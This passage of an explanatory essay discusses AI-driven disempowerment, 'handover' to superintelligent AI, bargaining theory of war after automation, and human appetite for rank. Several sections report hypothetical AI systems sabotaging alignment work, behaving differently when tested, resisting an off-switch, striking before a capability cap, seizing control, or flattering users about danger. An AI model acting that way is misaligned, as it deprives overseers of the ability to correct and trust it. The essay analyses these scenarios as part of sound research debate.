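Davidson doesn't expect most people to do well. He thinks economic power would probably concentrate among a small number of owners, executives and officials, but he disputes the claim that they would lose control too. If he is right, some humans would stay in control, but most people still couldn't change the outcome if they came to want a different one. For them the result would be much the same as the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

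### Would AI advisers warn their users?

Davidson's main objection is that if engineers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, leaders will have truthful assistants far cleverer than any human adviser. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power when such assistants could warn them beforehand. He accepts that everyone could be disempowered even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

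Good advice would help with mistakes, but it would help less with the problem facing North and South. An honest adviser in each capital could explain the danger and also correctly point out that holding back alone would make things worse. The advisers might help draft and police a treaty, but the two governments would still have to want one. It also matters whom an adviser serves, because an AI system that faithfully serves a ministry may protect the ministry's budget and powers against the minister formally in charge of it.

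Davidson also tried to build the best case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their products. In this scenario, systems that sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own give their users an advantage over other people, though humans as a group lose. Users adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that an AI's wishes matter as much as theirs. They choose assistants that play down the long-term danger, and they take warnings as an attack on their status. People who refuse to join in lose ground.

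This version of the argument assumes AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't try to seize power. Davidson doubts this would last, because people would set millions of fast AI researchers to work on improving alignment. Those researchers would either be reliable enough to make progress or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger. He allows for a middle case, in which the technical problem is solved but people don't choose truthful systems. His best case for the argument therefore depends on human motives, since users could get honest advice but prefer flattery and an edge over their neighbours.

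A different objection is that losing control might be good. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and closed-minded, and compares leaving important decisions to them with leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, argued in a guest essay for Forethought that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values as a result. That claim is about who ought to decide, and it doesn't make it any more likely that people will decide.

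### The argument in late 2026

By October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) had brought gradual disempowerment to the general public, but there was still little direct evidence of it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) covered an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. The article noted that the wider loss of influence was a possible future that no one had measured. The study's finding fits more than one view, because employees in supervisory roles may or may not have effective control.

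Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks AI agents are still too unreliable to take over suddenly, and expects the danger to come from efforts to make AI reliable. Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable by starting in sunny Phoenix suburbs with new roads on a grid, and the cars have now driven over 270 million miles. Skorburg fears that employers will make other kinds of AI reliable by rebuilding human work around what it can handle. People may then find it hard to take the work back, even if nobody forbids it.

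Some people in the AI industry expect to give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, but that he couldn't see any other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found this view common there. People call the idea "handover", meaning that humanity survives in comfort while an AI decides where civilisation goes.

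Handover differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody chooses it, but people could end up in the same position, well provided for and politically powerless. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the AI was still acting in their interests, and that a permanent transfer would bind later generations. The point about later generations holds even if the AI is as kind as its makers hope, because those generations still couldn't take back control.

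Teslo discusses Scott Alexander, who worried in 2016 about an economy that served nobody. She reads a recent essay of his as favouring a handover in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

It is hard to say how many people agree with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo's figure is her own estimate, not a survey result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly rejected the idea in late November, but Williams thinks his earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest support for it.

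Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, takes the disavowals more seriously but doubts that they amount to much. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have both rejected handover. Barak wants people to keep control by monitoring AI systems and using aligned ones to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do so. The only alternative that Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligent AI.

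He also quotes Teslo, who said that some people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations end up bringing the technology about faster whatever their original goal was. These are anecdotes, and people who profit from a race have an obvious reason to call it unstoppable. But they describe the position of North and South from the inside, since the builders want a different outcome and don't believe that wanting it will change what they do. In 2026, a government could still impose a different outcome on all of them at once, while it depends on human voters, taxpayers and officials.

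## The view that rivalry will outlast scarcity

Governments that keep control of their machines can still use them against each other. Whether they would want to after full automation depends on why people fight, and some optimists think people fight only because resources are scarce.

### Would plenty end war?

In *Scarcity Causes All Wars and Violence*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2012) argues that every war is about land and the resources that come from it. Leaders use religion and ideology to unite their side, and it hardly matters which beliefs they use. Once people can print whatever they need, including spaceships to carry them to empty planets, the blogger argues, they will have nothing left to fight over.

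Blood feuds and struggles over rank look like exceptions to the thesis that scarcity causes conflict. Singularity Utopia replies that feuds are left over from earlier struggles to survive, and that high rank matters because it brings more resources. That may explain where these motives came from, but a motive can persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. People presumably evolved to like sugar because it was scarce, and they still like it now that it is plentiful. If rank counts as a scarce resource, producing more goods can't end that scarcity. The thesis also fits badly with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's count of the motives behind past wars, in which standing is a much more common motive than material interest.

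*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests a weaker and more plausible claim, that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict while other sources remain. People could go on using AI to fight over rank, beliefs and old grievances. A nation that hates its neighbour, for example, can attack it with robots as readily as with conscripts.

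But hatred and ambition aren't enough to produce a war, since bitter disputes usually don't lead to one. Whether automation would make war more likely depends on what keeps disputes peaceful now.

### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys lives, money and buildings, so for almost any war there is a peaceful deal that both sides would have preferred. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses a simple model of bargaining to explain why governments so often fail to reach such a deal.

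Suppose countries A and B both claim a province, and each values the whole of it at 1. If they fight, A takes it all with probability p. Whoever wins, the war leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b, in the same units. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A won't accept a share smaller than p − a, and B won't let A have more than p + b. Both sides prefer any division between those two figures to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

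If A has a 60% chance of winning and the war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the province's value, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both prefer peace as long as A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the province. This range of deals is 0.2 wide because that is the combined damage the war would do to the two sides. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, the range would shift to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide.

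Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

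The other reason is a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a deal to war, but one of them will be able to break it later, and no court or police force can enforce it.

Fearon accepts that secrecy and mistrust are constant features of international politics. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can still show what would make wars more or less likely.

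It also supports part of the scarcity thesis, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. Suppose war would cost each side 10 and the province is worth 100, which gives the cost of 0.1 used above. If abundance reduces the province's value to 20, the same war would cost each side half the value of the prize. A would now settle for a tenth of the province, and B would rather hand over all of it than fight. Abundance therefore makes peace easier when the dispute is over ordinary goods. But the value of a holy city or of being the leading power need not fall as production increases, and automation could also change the cost of war.

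### Cheaper wars, first place and revenge

Suppose machines do the fighting and each side's expected loss from war falls from 0.1 to 0.02. A still has a 60% chance of winning, so the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal is still possible, but there is much less room for error. If A wrongly believes its chance is 65%, it will demand at least 0.63, and B will offer at most 0.62. With losses of 0.1, the same mistake would not have ruled out a deal, because A would have accepted as little as 0.55 and B would have conceded up to 0.7.

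Such mistakes may also become more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computers. But they also think AI could help governments monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging each other. If it did that well enough, the narrower range might not matter.

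Wars between major powers would probably still bring heavy losses. Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to protect cities from nuclear attack. A defender can hide submarines, deploy decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, and an attacker can't rehearse the thousands of steps that would all have to work in a real attack. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, wars with light losses would mostly be fought against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that isn't vital to a country that has them.

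He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster. This makes strength less important and how much each side cares more important. A government that would risk its cities for its honour or religion therefore has an advantage over one that only wants the province's minerals, and material abundance wouldn't remove that advantage.

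The second change to the example is in what the two sides want. The costs are 0.1 each again, but A and B are now competing to be the recognised leading power, so one gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing. Both outcomes lie outside the bargaining range, because whichever side came second would expect to get more by fighting (0.5 for A, 0.3 for B).

Fearon thinks few disputes are over something that can't be divided, because governments can link one issue to another, take turns or pay compensation. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He concedes that such arrangements are often politically impossible. A quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and he doubts anyone suggested letting the two candidates alternate.

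Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that a peaceful deal exists even when the prize is indivisible. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of first place. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both do better than by fighting for the same odds. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still fight for an expected 0.3. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment, since the lottery works only if the loser can be trusted to accept the result.

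A lottery may settle disputes over standing less well than disputes over land. A province is just as fertile if its owner won it in a lottery, but other countries might not regard a lottery's winner as the leading power. If so, a government that wants standing would reject the lottery even if it fully trusted its opponent to honor the result, because winning wouldn't bring it that standing.

Revenge can eliminate the bargaining range even when the two countries can divide the province. Suppose A gains an extra 0.25 from hurting B, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.75 to A, but B will concede no more than 0.7. Fearon allows for this exception when he says that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

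In this example, A needs a large grudge to go to war, because the pleasure of revenge has to exceed the war's total cost of 0.2. If the machines reduce that total to 0.04, a grudge worth 0.05 is enough. People could therefore go to war over resentments that they now put up with because acting on them would cost too much. However, a war that destroys only B's machines might give A little satisfaction. If A wants people to suffer, it has to attack people, and B then has a strong reason to retaliate in kind, which raises the cost of the war again.

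### Paying off people who already have plenty

If A and B can't share first place, A could take it and pay B to accept second. In the example, the payment must be worth at least 0.3 to B, which is what B could expect from fighting, and no more than 0.5 to A. After full automation, both countries might already have almost everything that money can buy, so it is unclear whether such a payment would still work.

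The model suggests that wealth alone doesn't make the bribe fail, though this is only an inference, since nobody has tried to bribe a country under full automation. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to people's satisfaction. If A and B both become a hundred times richer, the payment has to be a hundred times larger, but A can afford it just as easily as before.

The result is different if people eventually have enough machine-made goods. In Trammell's example, someone who already consumes ten units gains almost nothing from more. A would lose almost nothing by offering B unlimited quantities of these goods, but B would have almost no reason to accept.

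The two countries could still trade in things that remain scarce. One might lead the main international council while the other had the first settlement on Mars, or one might apologise for an old massacre in return for the other withdrawing a claim. Such trades work best if the rivals care about several contests and rank them differently, and don't work if both care only about the same one. Research on sacred values suggests that some people take an offer of money as an insult, so a payment could make matters worse.

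It is harder to compensate a side for giving up revenge than for accepting second place. In the example above, the two sides together get 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 from a war and only 1 from peace. B can't make up the difference by giving away more of the province. It has to offer something that matters more to A than to B, such as handing over the official who ordered the original crime.

### When property is worth seizing

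There is an economic argument that greed could cause wars after automation too. In a rich country today, much of the wealth comes from people's skills, which are hard to seize because people can flee, hide or work badly. An invader also loses them as customers and suppliers, so trading with a weak neighbour is usually more profitable than conquering it.

Suppose a country earns 100 a year, of which 60 comes from work and 40 from land, minerals and machines. An invader might capture the 40 but would struggle to get much of the 60. After full automation, perhaps 95 comes from land, minerals and machines, and the invader could run the captured mines and factories with copies of its own AI systems. It would no longer need the inhabitants, so it would lose little by driving them out or killing them. The profits from trade would also restrain it less, because it could seize what it used to buy.

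Automation could thus cheapen human labour, which used to make conquest unprofitable, while making land and raw materials relatively more valuable. This could happen even if consumers had plenty, because a government that wants as many data centres as possible can always use more land.

A defender could make conquest less attractive by rigging its factories to destroy themselves or erase the software that runs them, although it couldn't do the same to farmland or ore. A nuclear power could also threaten the invader's cities.

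In Fearon's model, a more valuable prize doesn't cause a war by itself. A strong country could demand tribute, and a weak one could pay it instead of fighting. The economic argument therefore supports a prediction of more extortion better than a prediction of more war.

Tribute can also fail to keep the peace if it makes the stronger side even stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A demand for chip factories or power plants would raise the same fear, since whoever received them could use them to build more machines and then make a larger demand.

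### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A country can also go to war over power that its rival doesn't have yet. Fearon argues that a declining country may attack even if it never expects its rival to invade, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

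Powell shows how large the shift in power has to be. Call the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning Δ, and the fraction of the prize that war destroys d. If the rise is permanent and the declining country cares enough about the future, it does better to attack now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining country gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 4%, a rise of just over 4 points is enough. Automation could make preventive war more tempting both by making power shift faster and by making war less destructive.

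In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether a race to build advanced AI would have this effect. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a rival's monopoly. This may be partly because a country that already had AGI would expect to win.

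Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that in the final version of their study, the risk of an attack depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will keep that advantage. Spreading data centres out and hardening them would make an attack less useful.

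The danger depends partly on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that this is wrong, at least when it comes to invading a nuclear power. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government could attack because it fears a disarming strike that its rival cannot carry out.

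The practical objections are strong too. Some strategists have proposed that the great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither would have reliable intelligence about the other's progress, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. These are good reasons to doubt that either country would calmly plan such a war, but weaker reasons to doubt that one could start in a panic.

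All this applies to the years when one country is pulling ahead. Once every major power had fully automated its economy, their relative strength might stabilize, and the temptation to strike early would fade. But their relative strength could also keep shifting if each new generation of machines gave its owner a new lead. Either way, the motive for striking early is mainly security, so making everyone rich wouldn't remove it.

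Even a stable balance can lead to war if it is expensive enough to maintain. Powell notes that a country may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. If A and B must together spend the equivalent of 0.25 on arms to keep the peace, and a war costing 0.2 would end that need, fighting is cheaper. Machines that build other machines would make each weapon cheaper, but rivals who care about being ahead might respond by building more.

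### Wars that kill nobody at home

Leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, which Fearon mentions as a separate explanation of war. Democracy gives leaders more to lose, because voters who lose their children can remove the government. The United States lost about 58,000 soldiers in Vietnam, and the reaction at home made American governments wary of similar wars for years.

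If robots do the fighting, voters lose one of their strongest reasons to object. A prime minister who wants to punish an insult or impress a rival could do so without any of the country's soldiers dying. In the model, *a*, the cost that matters to the decision, falls even if the war does great damage abroad. Automation would presumably change democracies more than dictatorships, where leaders already worry less about casualties. Russia, for example, has kept fighting in Ukraine through years of very heavy losses.

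However, the same machines would spare many people who now die in wars, so total deaths could fall even if wars became more frequent. A side that was losing the battle between robots would also have a reason to attack the other side's cities, since that might be the only way left to hurt it. Voters who expected such attacks would still have reason to oppose the war, so that restraint is most likely to disappear in wars against enemies who can't strike back.

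### Humans against AIs

Fearon's model doesn't require either side to be human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies it to a conflict between people and AI systems. He assumes that the AIs have goals that clash with ours, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as humanity, since vastly stronger AIs would have no reason to bargain. Under these assumptions, he thinks peace would be harder to keep than it is between nations.

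His first reason is information failures. War is more likely when two sides disagree about who would win, and AI is unusually hard to assess. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, nobody can see exactly how an AI system will pursue its goals, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile servant, so they would put their chance of winning at 100% and see no need to bargain.

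Goldstein acknowledges the objection that something can be hard to estimate without the two sides disagreeing about it. He replies that people and AIs may analyse evidence in different ways and that both may bluff. But uncertainty can also make each side cautious. People can also study an AI system more closely than a foreign army, because a developer can copy the system and test it thousands of times. They would learn less from these tests if the system behaved differently when it recognised them.

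His second reason is that power can shift. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may come to improve themselves. A promise an AI makes while weak may mean little once it is strong, so people have a reason to attack early, and the AI has a reason to strike before they do. Some of the most natural compromises would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it.

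Goldstein cites Fearon's later finding that rational rivals can often keep bargaining when power shifts gradually, so steady AI progress would be less dangerous than sudden jumps. Goldstein therefore proposes capping AI capabilities. A cap might help if people imposed it early, but announcing one to an already powerful AI would give it another reason to act before the cap took effect. Rendall and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that AI could help countries make binding commitments. If people could verify an AI's promises by inspecting how it works, the commitment problem might be easier to solve with an AI than with a foreign government. But the AI would also have to trust people, whom it couldn't inspect in the same way.

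Goldstein's third reason, missing focal points, is about how far a war would spread. A focal point is an obvious place to stop, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates its importance with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

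Human armies can reach that level of confidence partly because they have similar things to lose. Each can spare the other's cities and expect the same in return. An AI may have no cities, civilians or prisoners, and its data centres may be in the middle of human towns.

In his 1995 article, Fearon doubted that a few rivals would have much trouble with a game of this kind, because both sides prefer the same outcome and can talk to each other. AI systems that learned from human writing would also know about rivers, borders and the Geneva Conventions. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetries, for example by matching each human city with a cluster of computers or by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. So the lack of focal points is the easiest of his three problems to fix in advance, provided that both sides want a limited war.

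One reader of an online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thought it unlikely that all humans would line up against all AIs. That seems right, since a government at war would probably want AI systems on its side, and the fighting might look more like a civil war with people and machines in both camps. Goldstein replies that his argument requires only one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, strong enough to compete with states. Another reader said that an AI disaster might resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, with nobody to bargain with, in which case neither the model nor Goldstein's remedies would apply.

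Fear alone can also cause conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either stays peaceful or tries to seize control. The game has one stable outcome in which neither side attacks and another in which both do, because each side has more reason to attack if it expects the other to.

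Motives other than economic gain could push people towards violence. Goldstein compares conflict with AIs to ethnic conflicts that broke out when one group feared for its safety or status. He thinks leaders might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a war to distract voters from problems at home. Such a leader would have a large audience after full automation, because people could live comfortably on dividends and still resent the machines for replacing them.

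## Does plenty end the contest for rank and the motives for war?

In some versions of the bargaining example, countries A and B fight for first place or for revenge. After full automation, they would do so only if people who had everything else still cared about rank or revenge. John Maynard Keynes expected that individuals, at least, would go on caring about rank. In a 1930 essay, he predicted that people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times richer within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought that growth could soon satisfy the absolute needs, but that the relative ones might have no limit, since the richer everyone is, the richer a person must be to stand out.

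He was roughly right about incomes, but he underestimated how much people want more income for its own sake. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, finds that satisfaction with life keeps rising with income, with no clear point at which it stops. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds about as much satisfaction as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Rich countries are also a good deal happier than poor ones, which would not be so if money pleased people only by raising them above their neighbours. But Stevenson also finds little relationship between a country's average income and whether its people felt proud of something they did the day before, which suggests that wealth provides comfort more than esteem.

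The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why growth can't satisfy relative needs. He contrasted the material economy, whose output can expand, with the positional economy, which consists of things that only some people can have or that lose their value when everyone has them. A cottage loses its empty view when other people build cottages nearby. A degree gives a job applicant less of an advantage as more applicants have one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

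Suppose ten houses stand on a lake, a hundred families want one, and the ten richest buy them for $500,000 each. If everybody becomes ten times richer, the same ten can outbid the rest again, at roughly $5 million each. The other ninety families can buy ten times as much furniture as before, but they still can't get a house on the lake.

Some people think relative needs would keep everyone at work even if no work were necessary. Prada sells a pair of trainers for €870, and most of their appeal comes from the visible logo. If every household had a machine that made any object for free, anyone could have a pair, and wearing them would impress no one. People who wanted to impress would look for something the machine couldn't make, most obviously another person's time. Hand-sewn shirts, human waiters and other human-intrinsic goods would become luxuries. Customers couldn't trade things that everyone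 already had for these luxuries, so they would have to offer some of their own time in return, and a labour market would survive.

The argument works only if people keep showing their rank through what they buy, instead of switching to showing it through the machines they own, a change Trammell thought possible. It also assumes that the wish for rank is strong and widespread. Researchers have tried to measure whether it is.

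### Earning less to be ahead

In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health a questionnaire with twelve choices between imaginary worlds. In one choice, respondents could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, so anyone who chose the first gave up half of their purchasing power to be ahead. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% did. Respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in holiday time.

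Nobody in the survey gave up actual money, and people at one public health school aren't typical of humanity. Some may also have doubted that prices would stay the same in a world where everyone else earned twice as much as they did. If so, they may have picked the first world to be able to afford a house, rather than to rank above other people.

*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. They could choose €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000, choose €4,000 while others earned €6,000, or answer "I do not have a preference". Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, even though this meant giving up a quarter of the higher income, compared with half in Solnick and Hemenway's questionnaire. The share may be lower partly because the earlier questionnaire had no "no preference" option. People who said they often compared themselves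 with others were more likely to choose to be ahead, so the question does seem to measure concern with rank.

People who were satisfied with their household income were also somewhat more likely to choose being ahead over having a larger sum, although this link was statistically significant only when Behringer and colleagues controlled for several other attitudes. They suspect that people who feel short of money take the larger sum because they need it. If so, plenty would increase the share of people who put rank first. The evidence is thin because the study compared people at a single point in time and did not follow anyone as they grew richer.

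The pattern also appears outside the West. A 2007 follow-up by Solnick and her co-authors found very small differences between Chinese and American students, according to Carlsson and Qin, who surveyed households in rural China.

The most damaging criticism of Solnick and Hemenway's survey is that it gave people no way to choose equality. *Is the positional bias an artefact?* (Celse, 2012) repeated the survey with an extra world in which everyone had the same, and most people chose that one. *Greed and Social Preferences* (Macko, 2025) found a more even split among 137 online participants. On income, 54 chose equality, 51 chose to be ahead, and 32 chose the most money. Equality paid the same as being ahead, so the 54 who chose it could have outranked everyone without losing any income. Rank also mattered less for some goods than for others, and only 20 of the 137 wanted to be ahead of other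 people in sleep.

So perhaps a third of people would give up a lot for rank when they have other options. A contest can draw in more people than that, because those who don't want to be ahead may still dislike falling behind. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked university students to choose between higher income and shorter hours. The share choosing income was 36% when their choice had no effect on how they compared with others, and 47% when they had to compare themselves with people above them. If everyone reacts this way, they all work longer without moving up in rank.

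Looking richer than others may matter more to people than being richer. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran an experiment with 4,934 Americans in which a person's real income could differ from what others believed it to be. They estimate that people would give up about 0.26% of their income to have others think them 1% richer. Being richer than others without their knowing it mattered at most about a fifth as much as being seen to be richer.

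These estimates come from paying participants a bonus for guessing what most others would choose, which Bottan and colleagues take as a guide to what the participants themselves wanted. When asked directly, people on average preferred others to think them poorer. The researchers plausibly attribute this to embarrassment about vanity. But people also tend to think others care more about status than they do themselves, so some of the measured vanity may reflect participants' mistaken beliefs about others.

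The article *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income, not relative income. Actual choices are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but they rarely separate the two motives, because a pay rise brings both more goods and a higher rank. Full automation might separate them. If another million dollars bought almost nothing a person didn't already have, anyone who still tried to get it would presumably want it for the rank.

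### Would the contest stay harmless?

People can compete for rank without hurting anyone, as they do in chess. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still devote their lives to winning titles. People also tend to compare themselves with a fairly small group. In a large Finnish sample of people in mid-career, nearly half cared most about their rank within their own occupation, and few cared about their rank nationally. This leaves room for many separate contests, so someone who is bad at chess can still grow the best roses in the village. Full automation would eliminate the occupations within which many people now compare themselves, but they could join other groups.

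A contest for control of machines differs from a contest to grow the best roses because the winner gains power over people who never entered. Winning a flower show doesn't let a gardener decide what the runner-up plants, but someone who controls a city's power supply and police robots can decide whether the show is held.

Even a few people who want to command others could cause trouble. If 99.9% of a country's ten million adults were content with gardens and games, the other 10,000 would still prefer to compete for command, and they would put the most effort into getting it. The 99.9% figure is invented, and the surveys don't provide a better one, since Solnick and Hemenway asked about income and good looks, not about dominating others.

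If people mostly want others to see them as superior, as Bottan and colleagues estimate, a person who came to own nearly all the machines would have some reason to keep everyone else alive and well enough to admire the achievement, but this wouldn't be a reason to give them a vote.

The French court is a warning that a leisured class may choose war as well as trivial contests. Collier used the court as an example of people who quarrelled over hats because they had little else to do. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, writes that nobles also looked for honour in battle and pressed Louis XIV to go to war to give them the chance. By 1691 at least 3,000 of them were serving in his elite corps, and Louis wrote in his memoirs that he had officers he didn't need but who certainly needed him.

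Those nobles came from families that had prized fighting for centuries. People who grow up with games and gardens might never think of war as a way to win admiration. European gentlemen eventually stopped fighting duels but still cared about their reputations, so what a society admires can change a great deal even if its members still want to be admired.

### Ninety-four wars

Leaders and citizens may take a national victory as a personal success and a national defeat as a humiliation. Lebow thinks this explains why governments have spent so much on colonies, national airlines and space exploration, often without expecting to make money. He also thinks it is the main cause of war.

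To test this, he compiled a list of 94 wars between states from 1648 to the early twenty-first century. He included only wars that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one great power or a state trying to become one. Using histories and sometimes original documents, he decided who had started each war and why, and sorted the motives into five categories.

| Motive | Wars | Share of the 107 motives | Share of the 94 wars |
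|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

The counts add up to 107 because some wars have more than one motive. For example, Lebow assigns two motives to the American war against Spain in 1898. President McKinley and many senators wanted recognition for the United States as a great power, but they also feared yellow fever, which had spread from war-torn Cuba to the Gulf states. The 62 wars counted under standing therefore include some that also had other motives. In a later summary, *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, Lebow (2013) describes the 62 as wars in which standing was a primary or secondary motive.

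The changes over time are the most relevant evidence on whether plenty would end these motives. Most of the wars for material gain took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when rulers believed that the world's wealth was fixed and that one country could get richer only at another's expense. Such wars became rare once rulers came to think that trade could enrich both sides. This supports part of the scarcity thesis, although rulers' beliefs about scarcity changed first.

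Wars for standing didn't fade in the same way. Lebow finds standing among the motives in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth. The great powers became many times richer over that period, so the figures count against the idea that governments lose interest in rank as their countries grow rich. They can't show that governments would fight for rank alone, because high rank still brought material advantages and even the richest countries had far less than full automation might bring.

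### How far to trust the count

Lebow tried to assign motives in a way that worked against his own thesis. He counted a war as one for security if the initiator fought to preserve territory, independence or a regime. He gave the First World War a security motive as well as standing, although he thinks standing mattered more. He counts eight wars for material interest in one passage of his article and nine in another, but the difference hardly matters beside the 62 he counts for standing.

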